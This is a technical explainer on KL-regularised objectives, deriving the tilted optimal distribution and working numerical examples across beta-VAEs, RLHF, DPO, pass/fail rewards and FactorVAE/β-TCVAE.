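# KL-regularised objectives in generative modelling and preference fine-tuning

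## The KL penalty and the three methods that use it

A KL-regularised objective combines a score that training should raise with a penalty that grows as the trained model moves away from a chosen probability distribution, called the reference. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model has moved. Variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress images and other data into short codes, use this kind of objective, as does reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes language models on people's judgements of their output. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later and simpler alternative to RLHF, is derived from the same kind of objective, although its loss has no separate penalty term.

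In symbols, training looks for the distribution q that maximises

E_q[u] − β KL(q‖p_ref).

Here q is the distribution under training and p_ref is the reference. The main objective u assigns a number to each outcome, and E_q[u] is its average over outcomes drawn from q. The weight β sets the strength of the KL penalty. When β is zero, the reference has no effect. For positive β, the optimal q is proportional to p_ref · exp(u/β), so a larger β keeps it closer to p_ref. In most applications q also depends on an input, such as an image or a prompt, and training averages the whole expression over inputs.

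### What KL divergence measures

The definition is an average over samples:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q − log p].

The KL divergence KL(q‖p) is the average, over outcomes drawn from q, of their log-probability under q minus their log-probability under p. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Kingma and Welling (2019) base their account of VAE training on these two properties in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*.

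Suppose a trained model gives three outcomes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, where the reference gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then

KL(q‖p_ref) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats.

Single terms can be negative, as two of these are. Swapping the arguments changes both the ratios and the weights:

KL(p_ref‖q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.1682 + 0.1216 + 0.1386 ≈ 0.092 nats.

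KL divergence is not symmetric. KL(q‖p), where q is the trained model, is called the reverse KL, and KL(p‖q) is called the forward KL. All the penalties in the general form above are reverse KLs.

The gap between 0.085 and 0.092 looks harmless, but the two directions can disagree without limit. Let the trained model drop the third outcome and settle on 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The reverse KL is then a modest 0.295 nats, while the forward KL is infinite, because the reference still gives the third outcome some probability and the trained model gives it none. Now reverse the situation: if the trained model gives any probability at all to an outcome that the reference rules out, the reverse KL is infinite. A reverse KL penalty is therefore hard on novelty and fairly lenient about omission. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, describes the first half of this as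 a large penalty wherever the new model puts substantial probability on text that the reference finds unlikely. (He also calls the quantity a "KL distance", as most practitioners do, while pointing out that it is not a true distance.)

β is the gain in the main objective needed to offset each nat of KL divergence from the reference. Suppose the first of the three outcomes scores 1 and the others score 0. Moving from the reference to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) raises the average score from 0.5 to 0.7, a gain of 0.2, and adds 0.085 nats of divergence. At β = 1 the penalty is only 0.085, so the move improves the penalised objective, but at β = 5 the penalty is about 0.43 and the move makes it worse. The gain and the penalty are equal near β = 2.35.

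The penalty also splits into two parts that do different work:

−KL(q‖p_ref) = E_q[log p_ref] + H(q),

where H(q) is the entropy of q, a measure of how spread out it is. The first part favours outcomes that the reference finds likely. The second favours variety. In the running example they are −0.887 and 0.802 nats, which sum to −0.085. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, compared training with and without the second part. Adding only the reference's log-probability to the reward leads to a deterministic policy, one that always picks the single best next step; with the entropy part included, the optimal policy stays random.

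### The penalty on a whole text

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and nobody can list all possible responses to a prompt and sum over them. Fortunately the penalty breaks up along the text. The probability of a response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, and a logarithm turns the product into a sum. Write s_t for the prompt together with the tokens before position t. Then

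KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ Σ_t ( log π(y_t | s_t) − log π_ref(y_t | s_t) ) ],

where π is the model under training (the policy, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) and the average runs over responses that π itself generates. The KL of the whole text is the expected sum of its per-token log-ratios.

The log-ratio for a single response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. If the policy gave three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the reference gave them 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, the log-ratios are 0.223, −0.288 and 0.405. Their sum is 0.341, which is also the log of 0.27/0.192, the ratio of the two probabilities for the whole text. The sum could be negative for another response, but the average over many responses has to be non-negative.

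The per-token terms add, so KL tends to grow with length, and a figure in nats means little without the length of the text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, held one set of runs near 8 nats on continuations of 24 tokens, or only a third of a nat per token. But a log-ratio of 8 over a whole continuation means that the tuned model makes it about 3,000 times as likely as the original model does.

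### VAE, RLHF and DPO

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes a data point, such as an image, and returns a probability distribution over latent codes, which are short vectors of numbers. It typically returns a mean and a spread for each coordinate. The decoder takes a code drawn from that distribution and returns a distribution over images. The prior is a fixed distribution over codes, usually a Gaussian with mean zero and unit variance in every coordinate. To make a new image, one draws a code from the prior and decodes it, which works only if the decoder has trained on similar codes. Training therefore rewards accurate reconstruction of the input and penalises the KL from the encoder's distribution to the prior. Kingma and Welling show that the reconstruction term minus this penalty is a lower bound on the log-probability of the data. Higgins,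 Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiply the penalty by a weight β, so β = 1 gives the plain VAE. They hoped that with β above 1, single coordinates of the code would track single features of the image, such as the direction of the lighting.

RLHF tunes a language model that already writes passable text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual pipeline. The model is first fine-tuned on good example responses. People then compare pairs of responses from the fine-tuned model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response the higher score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses score well. The reference is normally the supervised model from the first stage. Ziegler and colleagues subtract β times the log-ratio from the reward of each response, both to keep responses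 in the region where the reward model is still valid and because the penalty acts as an entropy bonus. In their style experiments the penalty was also part of the task, because the human judges rated only the style of a continuation and the KL term had to keep it coherent and on topic.

DPO removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same penalised objective and rearrange its known solution to express a response's reward as β times its log-ratio, plus a term that cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. Training then becomes a classification problem on a fixed set of human comparisons, where the goal is to make the preferred response's log-ratio exceed that of the rejected one. The reference is the baseline for every log-ratio in the loss, so *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint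 as implicit. This is weaker than an explicit penalty. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the constraint is a property of the optimal solution and does not actively restrain the model during training.

| Method | What is trained | Main objective | Reference | What a larger β preserves | What a larger β costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beta-VAE | An encoder and a decoder; the penalty applies to the encoder | Log-probability of the input given its code | A prior over latent codes | Codes distributed like the prior | Reconstruction accuracy |
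| RLHF | A language model | Score from a reward model | The supervised fine-tuned model | The reference's habits of writing, including its variety | Reward |
| DPO | A language model | Fit to human comparisons | The supervised fine-tuned model, inside the loss | Response probabilities near the reference's | Fit to the preference data |

Keeping the model too close to its reference is a much more serious fault in the first row, the VAE, than in the other two. A VAE's prior is the same for every image, so if β is large enough to make the encoder's output equal the prior, the code carries no information about the image and the decoder can't reconstruct it. In RLHF, the reference is the starting language model, whose output depends on the prompt. A very large β gives back that model, which is still usable.

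Values of β also can't be compared from one row to the next. In a VAE the main objective is itself a log-probability, measured in nats like the penalty, so β is a pure ratio and 1 is a natural reference point. A reward model's scores have no natural unit, and if they all double, β must double too to keep the same balance. Ziegler and colleagues normalise the reward to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's samples, which makes β comparable at least between their own runs. Higgins and colleagues show results at β = 250 for photographs of celebrities and β = 5 for images of chairs. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of the course that goes with his book, gives 0.05 as the setting in open-instruct, a public codebase for tuning language models, but this doesn't mean that the VAE is thousands of times more conservative.

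VAE papers generally use "fidelity" for the accuracy of reconstructions. Higgins and colleagues, for instance, write of a trade-off between "reconstruction fidelity" and the quality of the latent representation. Raising β reduces fidelity in this sense, even though it increases closeness to the reference distribution. In RLHF, the penalty is meant to keep the model close to the original, so a reader from that field can easily take "fidelity" to mean this closeness and get the direction of the effect backwards.

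### Where the penalty came from

The use of the penalty in RLHF comes from control theory. In Todorov's (2009) formulation, a system has passive dynamics, meaning the way it moves when left alone. A controller may replace these with any other transition probabilities, but it incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the passive dynamics, in addition to a penalty for being in undesirable states. Jaques and colleagues adopted this idea, known as KL control, crediting Todorov and Kappen among others. They trained a network on melodies, kept a frozen copy as the reference, and then used reinforcement learning to teach the network rules of music theory without losing what it had learned from data. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as significantly more pleasing than those of the original network. Their formula divides the reward by a constant c and leaves the KL term unweighted, which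 is equivalent to the general form with β = c.

Higgins and colleagues derived the same expression at about the same time, but they started from a constrained problem, which was to reconstruct as well as possible while keeping the KL from the prior below a limit. The multiplier that enforces this limit is β.

Ziegler and colleagues, citing Jaques, applied the penalty to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a reward model they had trained on human comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same objective four years later. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use a KL penalty to a reference model, though many recipes that train on automatically checked answers have dropped it.

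## The best solution for a given β

For a given reference, main objective and positive β, one distribution beats all others, and its formula is short. Multiply each outcome's reference probability by exp(u/β), then rescale so that the results sum to one:

p_β(y) = p_ref(y) exp(u(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y p_ref(y) exp(u(y)/β).

This distribution is the tilted reference. Physicists call it a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026), control theorists, reinforcement-learning researchers and people who fine-tune language models arrived at it largely independently. In RLHF, Z is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute, but the formula still describes the target of training.

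### Deriving the optimum

The proof needs only the fact that KL divergence is never negative. Take the logarithm of the formula above and solve for u:

u(y) = β [log p_β(y) − log p_ref(y) + log Z].

Now substitute this into the penalised objective, writing the KL as an average over q:

E_q[u] − β KL(q‖p_ref)
= β E_q[log p_β − log p_ref + log Z] − β E_q[log q − log p_ref]
= β (log Z − E_q[log q − log p_β])
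= β [log Z − KL(q‖p_β)].

The log p_ref terms cancel and Z doesn't depend on q, so only KL(q‖p_β) depends on q. It reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p_β, so the best attainable value is β log Z. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the result in essentially this way. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same formula with calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to make the probabilities sum to one. Z has to be finite, which it is whenever the reward has an upper bound.

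In the earlier example, the reference was (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the first outcome scored 1 and the others 0. At β = 1, tilting multiplies the first probability by e and leaves the others unchanged, which gives 1.359, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing by their sum, Z = 1.859, gives a tilted reference of about (0.731, 0.161, 0.108), where the objective is ln 1.859 ≈ 0.620. For the hand-picked distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the objective is 0.7 − 0.085 = 0.615. The 0.005 difference is the hand-picked distribution's KL from the tilted reference. Part of it arises because the hand-picked distribution changes the ratio of the second outcome to the third from 3:2 to 2:1, which adds divergence without raising the score.

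A neural network can represent only some distributions, which may not include p_β, but the identity still applies. Any q falls short of the best value by β KL(q‖p_β), so maximising the objective over the available models means finding the one closest to p_β in reverse KL. This differs from the penalty, which measures distance from p_ref. In practice, however, Fan points out that many RLHF algorithms optimise surrogates that only approximate the penalised objective.

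### What β and the reward scale do

Dividing the formula for one outcome by the formula for another removes Z:

p_β(y)/p_β(y′) = [p_ref(y)/p_ref(y′)] · exp((u(y) − u(y′))/β).

If the reward for y is exactly β higher than the reward for y′, tilting multiplies the reference odds of y against y′ by e. If the rewards are equal, the odds don't change. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because rewards affect the odds only through their differences.

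Multiplying the rewards does move the optimum, because the reward and β enter only through their ratio: multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) makes this explicit by dividing the whole objective by the reward scale and calling what remains of the penalty coefficient β. (Rescaling the whole objective also rescales its gradient, which can matter to the optimiser but not to where the optimum lies.)

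As β grows, exp(u/β) approaches 1 for every outcome, so the tilted reference approaches the reference. As β shrinks towards zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring outcomes that have nonzero probability under the reference. If several outcomes tie for the best score, they share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities.

An outcome with zero probability under the reference stays at zero for every β, since no finite multiplier can raise it. Language models rarely assign a strict zero, because they usually give every token some chance. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the probability of a whole sequence can still be astronomically small, which has nearly the same effect. Suppose one response scores one point higher than the ordinary ones but is e⁵⁰ times less likely under the reference. The tilted distribution makes it as likely as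 they are only when β falls to 1/50. A training run that learns from its own samples would almost certainly never encounter that response, whatever β is.

Setting β to zero differs from letting it approach zero. At β = 0, every distribution over the top-scoring outcomes is equally good, so a model that always gives one correct answer scores the same as a model that varies among all of them. For any positive β, however small, the penalty breaks the tie in favour of the distribution that keeps the reference's proportions among those outcomes.

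### The same formula in a VAE

In a VAE the outcome is a latent code z, the reference is the prior p(z), and the main objective for an image x is the decoder's log p(x|z). Hold the decoder fixed for now. Since exp(log p(x|z)/β) is p(x|z)^(1/β), the best encoder is

q(z|x) ∝ p(z) p(x|z)^(1/β).

At β = 1, this solution is Bayes' rule. The best encoder returns the exact posterior, the distribution of codes that could have produced x, given the prior and the decoder. Z is then p(x), the total probability of the image. By the identity from the derivation, the plain VAE objective equals log p(x) minus the KL from the encoder to the exact posterior. This KL is the gap in the lower bound that Kingma and Welling describe.

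Raising β above 1 weakens the image's influence on the code, and lowering it below 1 strengthens it. For example, suppose the code is a single number with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and the decoder returns the code plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.25. For an input of 2, the exact posterior has mean 1.6 and variance 0.2. At β = 4 the best encoder has mean 1 and variance 0.5. At β = 40 it has mean 0.18 and variance 0.91, which is almost the prior. As β approaches zero, the variance goes to 0 and the mean goes to 2. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* (2023) likewise describes the β = 0 case as a deterministic autoencoder. In this example, setting β = 4 has the same effect as multiplying the decoder's noise variance by four. This is the scale rule from RLHF, with the noise level setting the scale of the reward.

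*Learning disentangled representation for classical models* (2021) describes β as an effective temperature, by analogy with physics, where heat spreads a system over more of its states. This spreading can be useful. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* that VAEs typically withstand larger disturbances of the input when their encoders have larger variances and means that are less sensitive to it.

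Most encoders can't return the tempered posterior exactly, because they treat the coordinates of the code as independent. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) gives a linear example in which the coordinates of the exact posterior are correlated, so such an encoder can only approximate it. It also shows that with a fixed decoder, β = 1 is best for learning the true latent variables. This is expected from the formula, since the optimal solution for any other β differs from the posterior. If a β above 1 produces more orderly codes, as Higgins and colleagues hoped, the improvement has to come from training the decoder as well.

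In the usual RLHF pipeline, the reward and the reference stay fixed while the policy learns. In a VAE, the "reward" is log p(x|z), and the decoder that computes it learns at the same time as the encoder, so every update to the decoder changes the encoder's target.

β also changes what the decoder learns. If the encoder were always at its optimum, the objective for an image would be β log Z, or

β log E_p(z)[p(x|z)^(1/β)].

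At β = 1 this is the log-probability of the image. For β above 1 it is lower, unless every code predicts the image equally well. Training a decoder at β = 4 therefore maximises something other than the probability of the data, even with a perfect encoder.

In practice, encoders are not always at their optimum, and the evidence on how closely they track it is mixed. In the experiments of *Learning disentangled representation for classical models*, on data from physical models, the encoder always converged faster than the decoder. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) tracks the means of the encoder and the exact posterior during training and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. As *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) summarises the result, the encoder falls back to the prior far earlier than the exact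 posterior does, because of autoregressive decoders, which produce their output one token at a time. The type of decoder probably explains the difference. A decoder that already sees the preceding tokens can predict the next one fairly well without a code, so the encoder has little signal to learn from early in training.

### RLHF as Bayesian inference

A VAE's encoder approximates a Bayesian posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that a language model trained with RLHF does too, and that this explains the KL penalty better than reward maximisation does.

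Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by a likelihood. In their account the prior is the original language model, π₀, as a distribution over texts. The evidence is an imagined event O, "optimality", which stands for the text being as people want it. The likelihood is the probability of that event given the text x, and they set it to exp(r(x)), where r is the reward. Z is the overall probability of O for texts from the original model. (The vocabulary is slippery here. Korbak and colleagues also call exp(r/β) itself the evidence, while in the VAE literature the "evidence" is the quantity that corresponds to Z.)

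If r(x) is the log-probability that a text x is inoffensive, then exp(r(x)) is a probability, and at β = 1 the tilted reference is exactly the original model conditioned on producing inoffensive text. For two texts with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 of being inoffensive, conditioning multiplies the odds of the first against the second by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, as Bayes' rule requires.

Most rewards aren't defined as the log-probability of an event. A probability can't exceed 1, so exp(r) can be one only if r is never positive, which the paper's appendix assumes "for technical reasons". If the reward has an upper bound, subtracting its maximum meets this condition, and the posterior doesn't change because the constant cancels in Z. But the evidence then has little meaning, because nobody observed an event with probability exp(r − r_max), and subtracting a larger constant would make that event less likely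 without changing the trained model.

β is the more serious difficulty. The appendix sets β = 1 and remarks that any other value can be absorbed into r. Algebraically this is right, but then the likelihood is no longer the one that gave the example its meaning. With the same two texts, β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, as if ten independent observations had all pointed the same way. β = 10 multiplies them by only 1.06. Ordinary Bayesian inference has no such dial: once the prior, the likelihood and the data are in place, there is one posterior. Fan is more careful and speaks of a "generalized Bayes update" with a pseudo-likelihood. Korbak and colleagues themselves concede that their perspective so far offers limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters, of which β is one.

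The argument for viewing RLHF as divergence minimisation doesn't depend on the exact value of β. Without a KL term, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring text or texts, and experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation have found that fluency and variety suffer in this way. Methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution, but aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning, work about as well as RLHF. On this argument, divergence minimisation, not reward maximisation, accounts for the success of RLHF. This is a reasonable case that divergence minimisation is the description that generalises better, but it can't show that reward maximisation is the wrong description of KL-regularised RL, because there the two are the same objective.

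They also note a regularity that their account doesn't explain: in RLHF experiments by Bai and colleagues, expected reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL from the original model. The tilted reference behaves this way when β is large, which keeps it near the reference. Its gain in average reward is then about σ²/β and its KL is about σ²/(2β²), where σ² is the variance of the reward under the reference, so the gain is about σ√(2·KL). But this relation describes the optima for different values of β, and a single training run needn't pass through them.

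The Bayesian reading is more useful for separating the choice of a target distribution from the problem of sampling from it. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), treats RLHF as a special case of matching a model to a target distribution, which makes reinforcement learning only one way of doing so. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses another method, which leaves the language model unchanged. It runs several copies of an agent in parallel, uses a small trained network to predict each copy's future reward, and at intervals drops the unpromising runs and duplicates the promising ones. As the number of copies grows, the weighted collection approaches the tilted reference, provided the predictions are accurate.

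This approach consistently beat prompting alone on simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, and with enough computation it beat a standard reinforcement-learning method. It is harder to judge how faithfully it samples the tilted reference. Hwang and colleagues write that in practice one may want only the best run, and selecting that run is no longer sampling from the posterior.

### Pass or fail

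The formula becomes completely explicit when a checker gives each response 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, as in the simplest form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Dymetman works this case out in his paper on binary rewards. Let A be the reference's pass rate. Tilting multiplies the probability of every passing response by e^(1/β) and leaves the failing ones alone before rescaling, so the new pass rate is

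μ = A e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A e^(1/β)).

In terms of odds, μ/(1 − μ) is A/(1 − A) times e^(1/β). Neither the passing nor the failing responses change their proportions among themselves, so the whole divergence comes from the split between the two groups. The KL from the reference is that between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability μ and the other with probability A:

KL(p_β‖p_ref) = μ ln(μ/A) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − A)).

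To find the β that yields a chosen pass rate, solve the odds equation:

1/β = ln(μ/(1 − μ)) − ln(A/(1 − A)).

Suppose the aim is for 90% of responses to pass. If the reference passes 10% of the time, β must be about 0.23, and the KL is about 1.76 nats. If it passes half the time, β is about 0.455 and the KL is 0.37 nats. A reference that already passes 90% of the time needs no tilting, so β is infinite. These three settings come from Dymetman, and his formulas give the rest of the table.

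| Reference pass rate A | β for a 90% pass rate | KL at that β (nats) | KL as β approaches 0 (nats) | Pass rate at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.147 | 3.82 | 4.61 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.228 | 1.76 | 2.30 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 88% |
| 0.9 | Infinite | 0 | 0.11 | 99% |

The KL stays below −ln A and approaches it as β goes to zero and the pass rate goes to 100%. In that limit, the tilted reference is the reference model conditioned on passing, the same distribution one would get by repeatedly sampling from the reference and keeping only the passes. A trained network may not reach this distribution. In a small experiment by Dymetman, training at a small β converged to a single passing sequence instead.

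The effect of a given β depends on the reference model. In the last column, β = 0.5 leaves one model failing 93% of the time and another almost never failing. A researcher who compares two base models at the same β is therefore also comparing two different target pass rates. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward. If the checker awarded 10 points for a pass, every β in the second column would be ten times larger. Dymetman suggests choosing μ instead of β, estimating A from a batch of the reference's own samples, and calculating β from μ and A.

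This is good advice for a single prompt or a set of similar ones, but he treats the model as one distribution over outputs, and a training set usually mixes easy and hard prompts. Suppose the reference passes 10% of the time on half of the prompts and 90% on the other half. Its average pass rate is 50%, so the formula gives β = 0.455 for a target of 90%. At that β, the odds of passing rise ninefold on every prompt. The pass rate becomes 50% on the hard prompts and about 99% on the easy ones, for an average of 74%, well short of the target.

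## The beta-VAE: holding latent codes close to a prior

For a fixed decoder, the best encoder is the tempered posterior of the previous section. A VAE has to learn the decoder as well, with only the images to learn from. The natural goal would be to raise log p(x), the log-probability of each training image, also known as the log evidence. But

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

is an integral over all possible codes, which nobody can compute for a neural-network decoder. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, maximise a lower bound on log p(x) instead, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

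log p(x) ≥ E_q(z|x)[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)).

The first term on the right measures reconstruction. Training draws a code z from the encoder's distribution q(z|x) and checks how probable the decoder makes the original image given that code. If the decoder returns a Gaussian with fixed variance, this is the squared pixel error with its sign reversed, up to scale and a constant. The second term is the penalty, which the beta-VAE multiplies by β:

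L_β(x) = E_q(z|x)[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)).

The best β depends on the limit that Higgins and colleagues place on the KL divergence. The right limit differs between datasets and architectures, so they estimate β by experiment.

### The cost of a Gaussian code

When the encoder returns a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² for a coordinate, its KL from the standard Gaussian prior (mean 0, variance 1) has an exact formula:

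KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) for one coordinate.

The cost of the whole code is the sum over its coordinates. A coordinate with mean 1 and variance 0.25 costs

½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) ≈ 0.82 nats.

If the encoder outputs a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 0.25 for one latent dimension, its KL divergence from the standard normal prior is 0.82 nats, with 0.5 from the shifted mean and 0.32 from the reduced variance. Halving the standard deviation, which lowers the variance to 0.0625, raises the divergence to 1.42 nats. Moving the mean to 3 and keeping the variance at 0.25 raises it to 4.82 nats. The divergence is zero only when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, as in the prior.

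The coordinate in the example has to improve the log-probability of the image by about 3.3 nats to be worth using at β = 4, compared with 0.82 nats at β = 1.

Since the penalty has an exact formula, only the reconstruction term needs random sampling. Kingma and Welling write the sampled coordinate as z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The randomness then comes from ε, so gradients can pass through μ and σ to the encoder. In their experiments, one draw per image was enough with batches of 100 images.

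### What the prior anchors

In RLHF, the reference is a distribution over the text that users will read, whereas a VAE's prior is a distribution only over latent codes. The VAE's KL penalty therefore does not compare generated images with real ones; the reconstruction term does.

The prior matters because the model generates new images by decoding codes drawn from it. If the encoder puts its codes in tight clusters with empty space between them, most draws from the prior land where the decoder was not trained. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a model of handwritten digits trained at β = 0.1. The model reconstructs its inputs almost to the pixel, but the images it generates from the prior are very poor.

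A VAE can generate plausible samples if the codes for all the images, taken together, cover the prior in the right proportions. The code for each image doesn't have to look like the prior, so the code for a 7 can occupy one small region and the code for a 3 another.

### Two parts of the penalty

Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, make this distinction exact. Let q(z) be the average code distribution, which one samples by picking a training image at random and then drawing a code for it. Adding and subtracting log q(z) inside the KL gives

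log q(z|x) − log p(z) = [log q(z|x) − log q(z)] + [log q(z) − log p(z)].

Averaging over images and their codes turns this into

average KL = I(x;z) + KL(q(z)‖p(z)).

The mutual information I(x;z) measures how much knowing the code z reduces uncertainty about which image x it came from. It is zero when every image has the same code distribution. The second part, the marginal KL, is zero when the distribution of codes across all images matches the prior.

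Suppose a dataset has only two images, whose one-dimensional Gaussian codes have means 1 and −1 and variance 0.25. Each code's KL divergence from the standard Gaussian prior is 0.82 nats. About 0.63 nats of this is mutual information between image and code, close to the maximum of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for two images. The remaining 0.19 nats is the marginal KL, which is above zero because an even mixture of the two codes isn't a standard Gaussian.

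The first part is the price of a useful code. The second can in principle fall to zero without making the model any weaker. If the data really came from the model and the encoder returned the exact posterior, the average code distribution would approach the prior as the dataset grew. Hoffman and Johnson checked how close a basic VAE comes to this on 60,000 images of handwritten digits:

| Coordinates in the code | ELBO | Average KL (nats) | I(x;z) (nats) | KL(q(z)‖p(z)) (nats) |
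|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −129.63 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | −88.95 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | −87.45 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

With 10 or 20 coordinates, nearly half of the penalty comes from the mismatch with the prior. In a poster, Hoffman and Johnson (2016) suggest that this happens because many small blobs have to fill a large spherical space, which gets harder as the number of coordinates grows. They propose more flexible priors with several peaks, which could fit the codes better.

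The mutual information is close to its maximum of ln 60,000 ≈ 11.0 nats, which depends only on the number of training images. A code reaches this maximum once it identifies which image it came from, so describing that image in more detail wouldn't raise the figure.

β affects the two parts over different ranges. Bozkurt, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Rate-Regularization and Generalization in VAEs*, measured both on simulated images of a J-shaped block that varied in colour, size, position and rotation. Above β = 1, the mutual information fell as β rose and the marginal KL was small. Below 1, the mutual information was stuck at its ceiling, and a smaller β mainly let the codes drift away from the prior. This drift did no harm to reconstructions of unseen images. In most settings these kept improving as β fell, except with shallow networks trained on sparse data, where there was an optimum.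 Bozkurt and colleagues conclude that the standard Gaussian prior doesn't usually help a VAE to generalise, though they tested fairly simple networks.

### Why a larger β might separate factors, and why it blurs

Higgins and colleagues had two reasons to hope that a β above 1 would give each factor of variation, such as an object's position, its own coordinate. A tight limit on the KL should favour an efficient code, and a prior with independent coordinates should favour a code with independent coordinates. If the true factors vary independently, a code with one coordinate per factor has both properties.

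Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, use the two-part split to identify which part of the KL term helps and which does harm. The marginal KL pulls the average code distribution towards a prior with independent coordinates, which encourages the code to separate factors of variation. Penalising the mutual information term removes information about the image from the code, which harms reconstruction. The beta-VAE multiplies both terms by the same β, so raising β to encourage separation also removes more information. If the loss is severe, the code no longer contains the factors it was supposed to separate.

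Raising β makes the decoder's images blurrier. The code distributions of similar images widen and overlap, so a code from the overlap could belong to any of them. Under squared error, the decoder's best output is then the average of those images. If they are portraits that share a pose but differ in their strands of hair, the average has a sharp pose and smooth hair. Fine detail is lost first because a nat of information about the position of a face corrects more pixels than a nat about one strand of hair.

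Independent coordinates don't guarantee separate factors. Suppose that lighting and pose are independent standard Gaussian variables. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent standard Gaussian variables, so a code made of these mixtures matches the prior just as well as one that gives lighting and pose a coordinate each. The marginal KL is the same for both codes, and any preference between them has to come from elsewhere, for example from the encoder's restriction to independent coordinates for each image. Higgins and colleagues note that older methods such as principal component analysis produce independent coordinates that generally don't line up with the factors.

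### FactorVAE and β-TCVAE

If only part of the penalty encourages separation, one can raise the weight on that part alone. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the marginal KL once more. For a prior with independent coordinates,

KL(q(z)‖p(z)) = KL(q(z)‖∏_j q(z_j)) + Σ_j KL(q(z_j)‖p(z_j)).

The first term on the right is the total correlation, TC(z). It measures how far the average code distribution is from what it would be if its coordinates were independent. Despite its name, it is sensitive to every kind of dependence, not only correlation. The second term measures how far each coordinate's distribution is from its prior.

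Chen and colleagues call their method β-TCVAE because they write β for the weight on the total correlation. Here that weight is w, to keep it apart from the weight on the whole KL. The objective, averaged over images, is

E[log p(x|z)] − I(x;z) − w TC(z) − Σ_j KL(q(z_j)‖p(z_j)).

Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE subtracts an extra penalty from the ordinary bound:

ELBO − γ TC(z).

The ELBO already contains the total correlation, TC(z), with weight 1, so the two objectives are the same when γ = w − 1, as *Variational Mutual Information Maximization Framework for VAE Latent Codes* (2020) also notes. The methods differ in how they estimate TC(z), which is hard to estimate because q(z) is a mixture with one component per training image.

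FactorVAE trains a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish codes drawn from q(z) from shuffled codes. Kim and Mnih make the shuffled codes by permuting each coordinate separately across a batch, which destroys any dependence between coordinates. If D is the probability the discriminator assigns to a code being unshuffled, log(D/(1 − D)) estimates the log-ratio inside the total correlation, and its average over unshuffled codes estimates TC(z).

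β-TCVAE needs no second network. It estimates q(z) from the images in the current batch, but a plain average over a random batch would usually be too low, because most codes are very improbable under every image except their own. Chen and colleagues therefore always include the image that produced the code and reweight the sum. Their estimate is still biased, but it adds no settings to tune.

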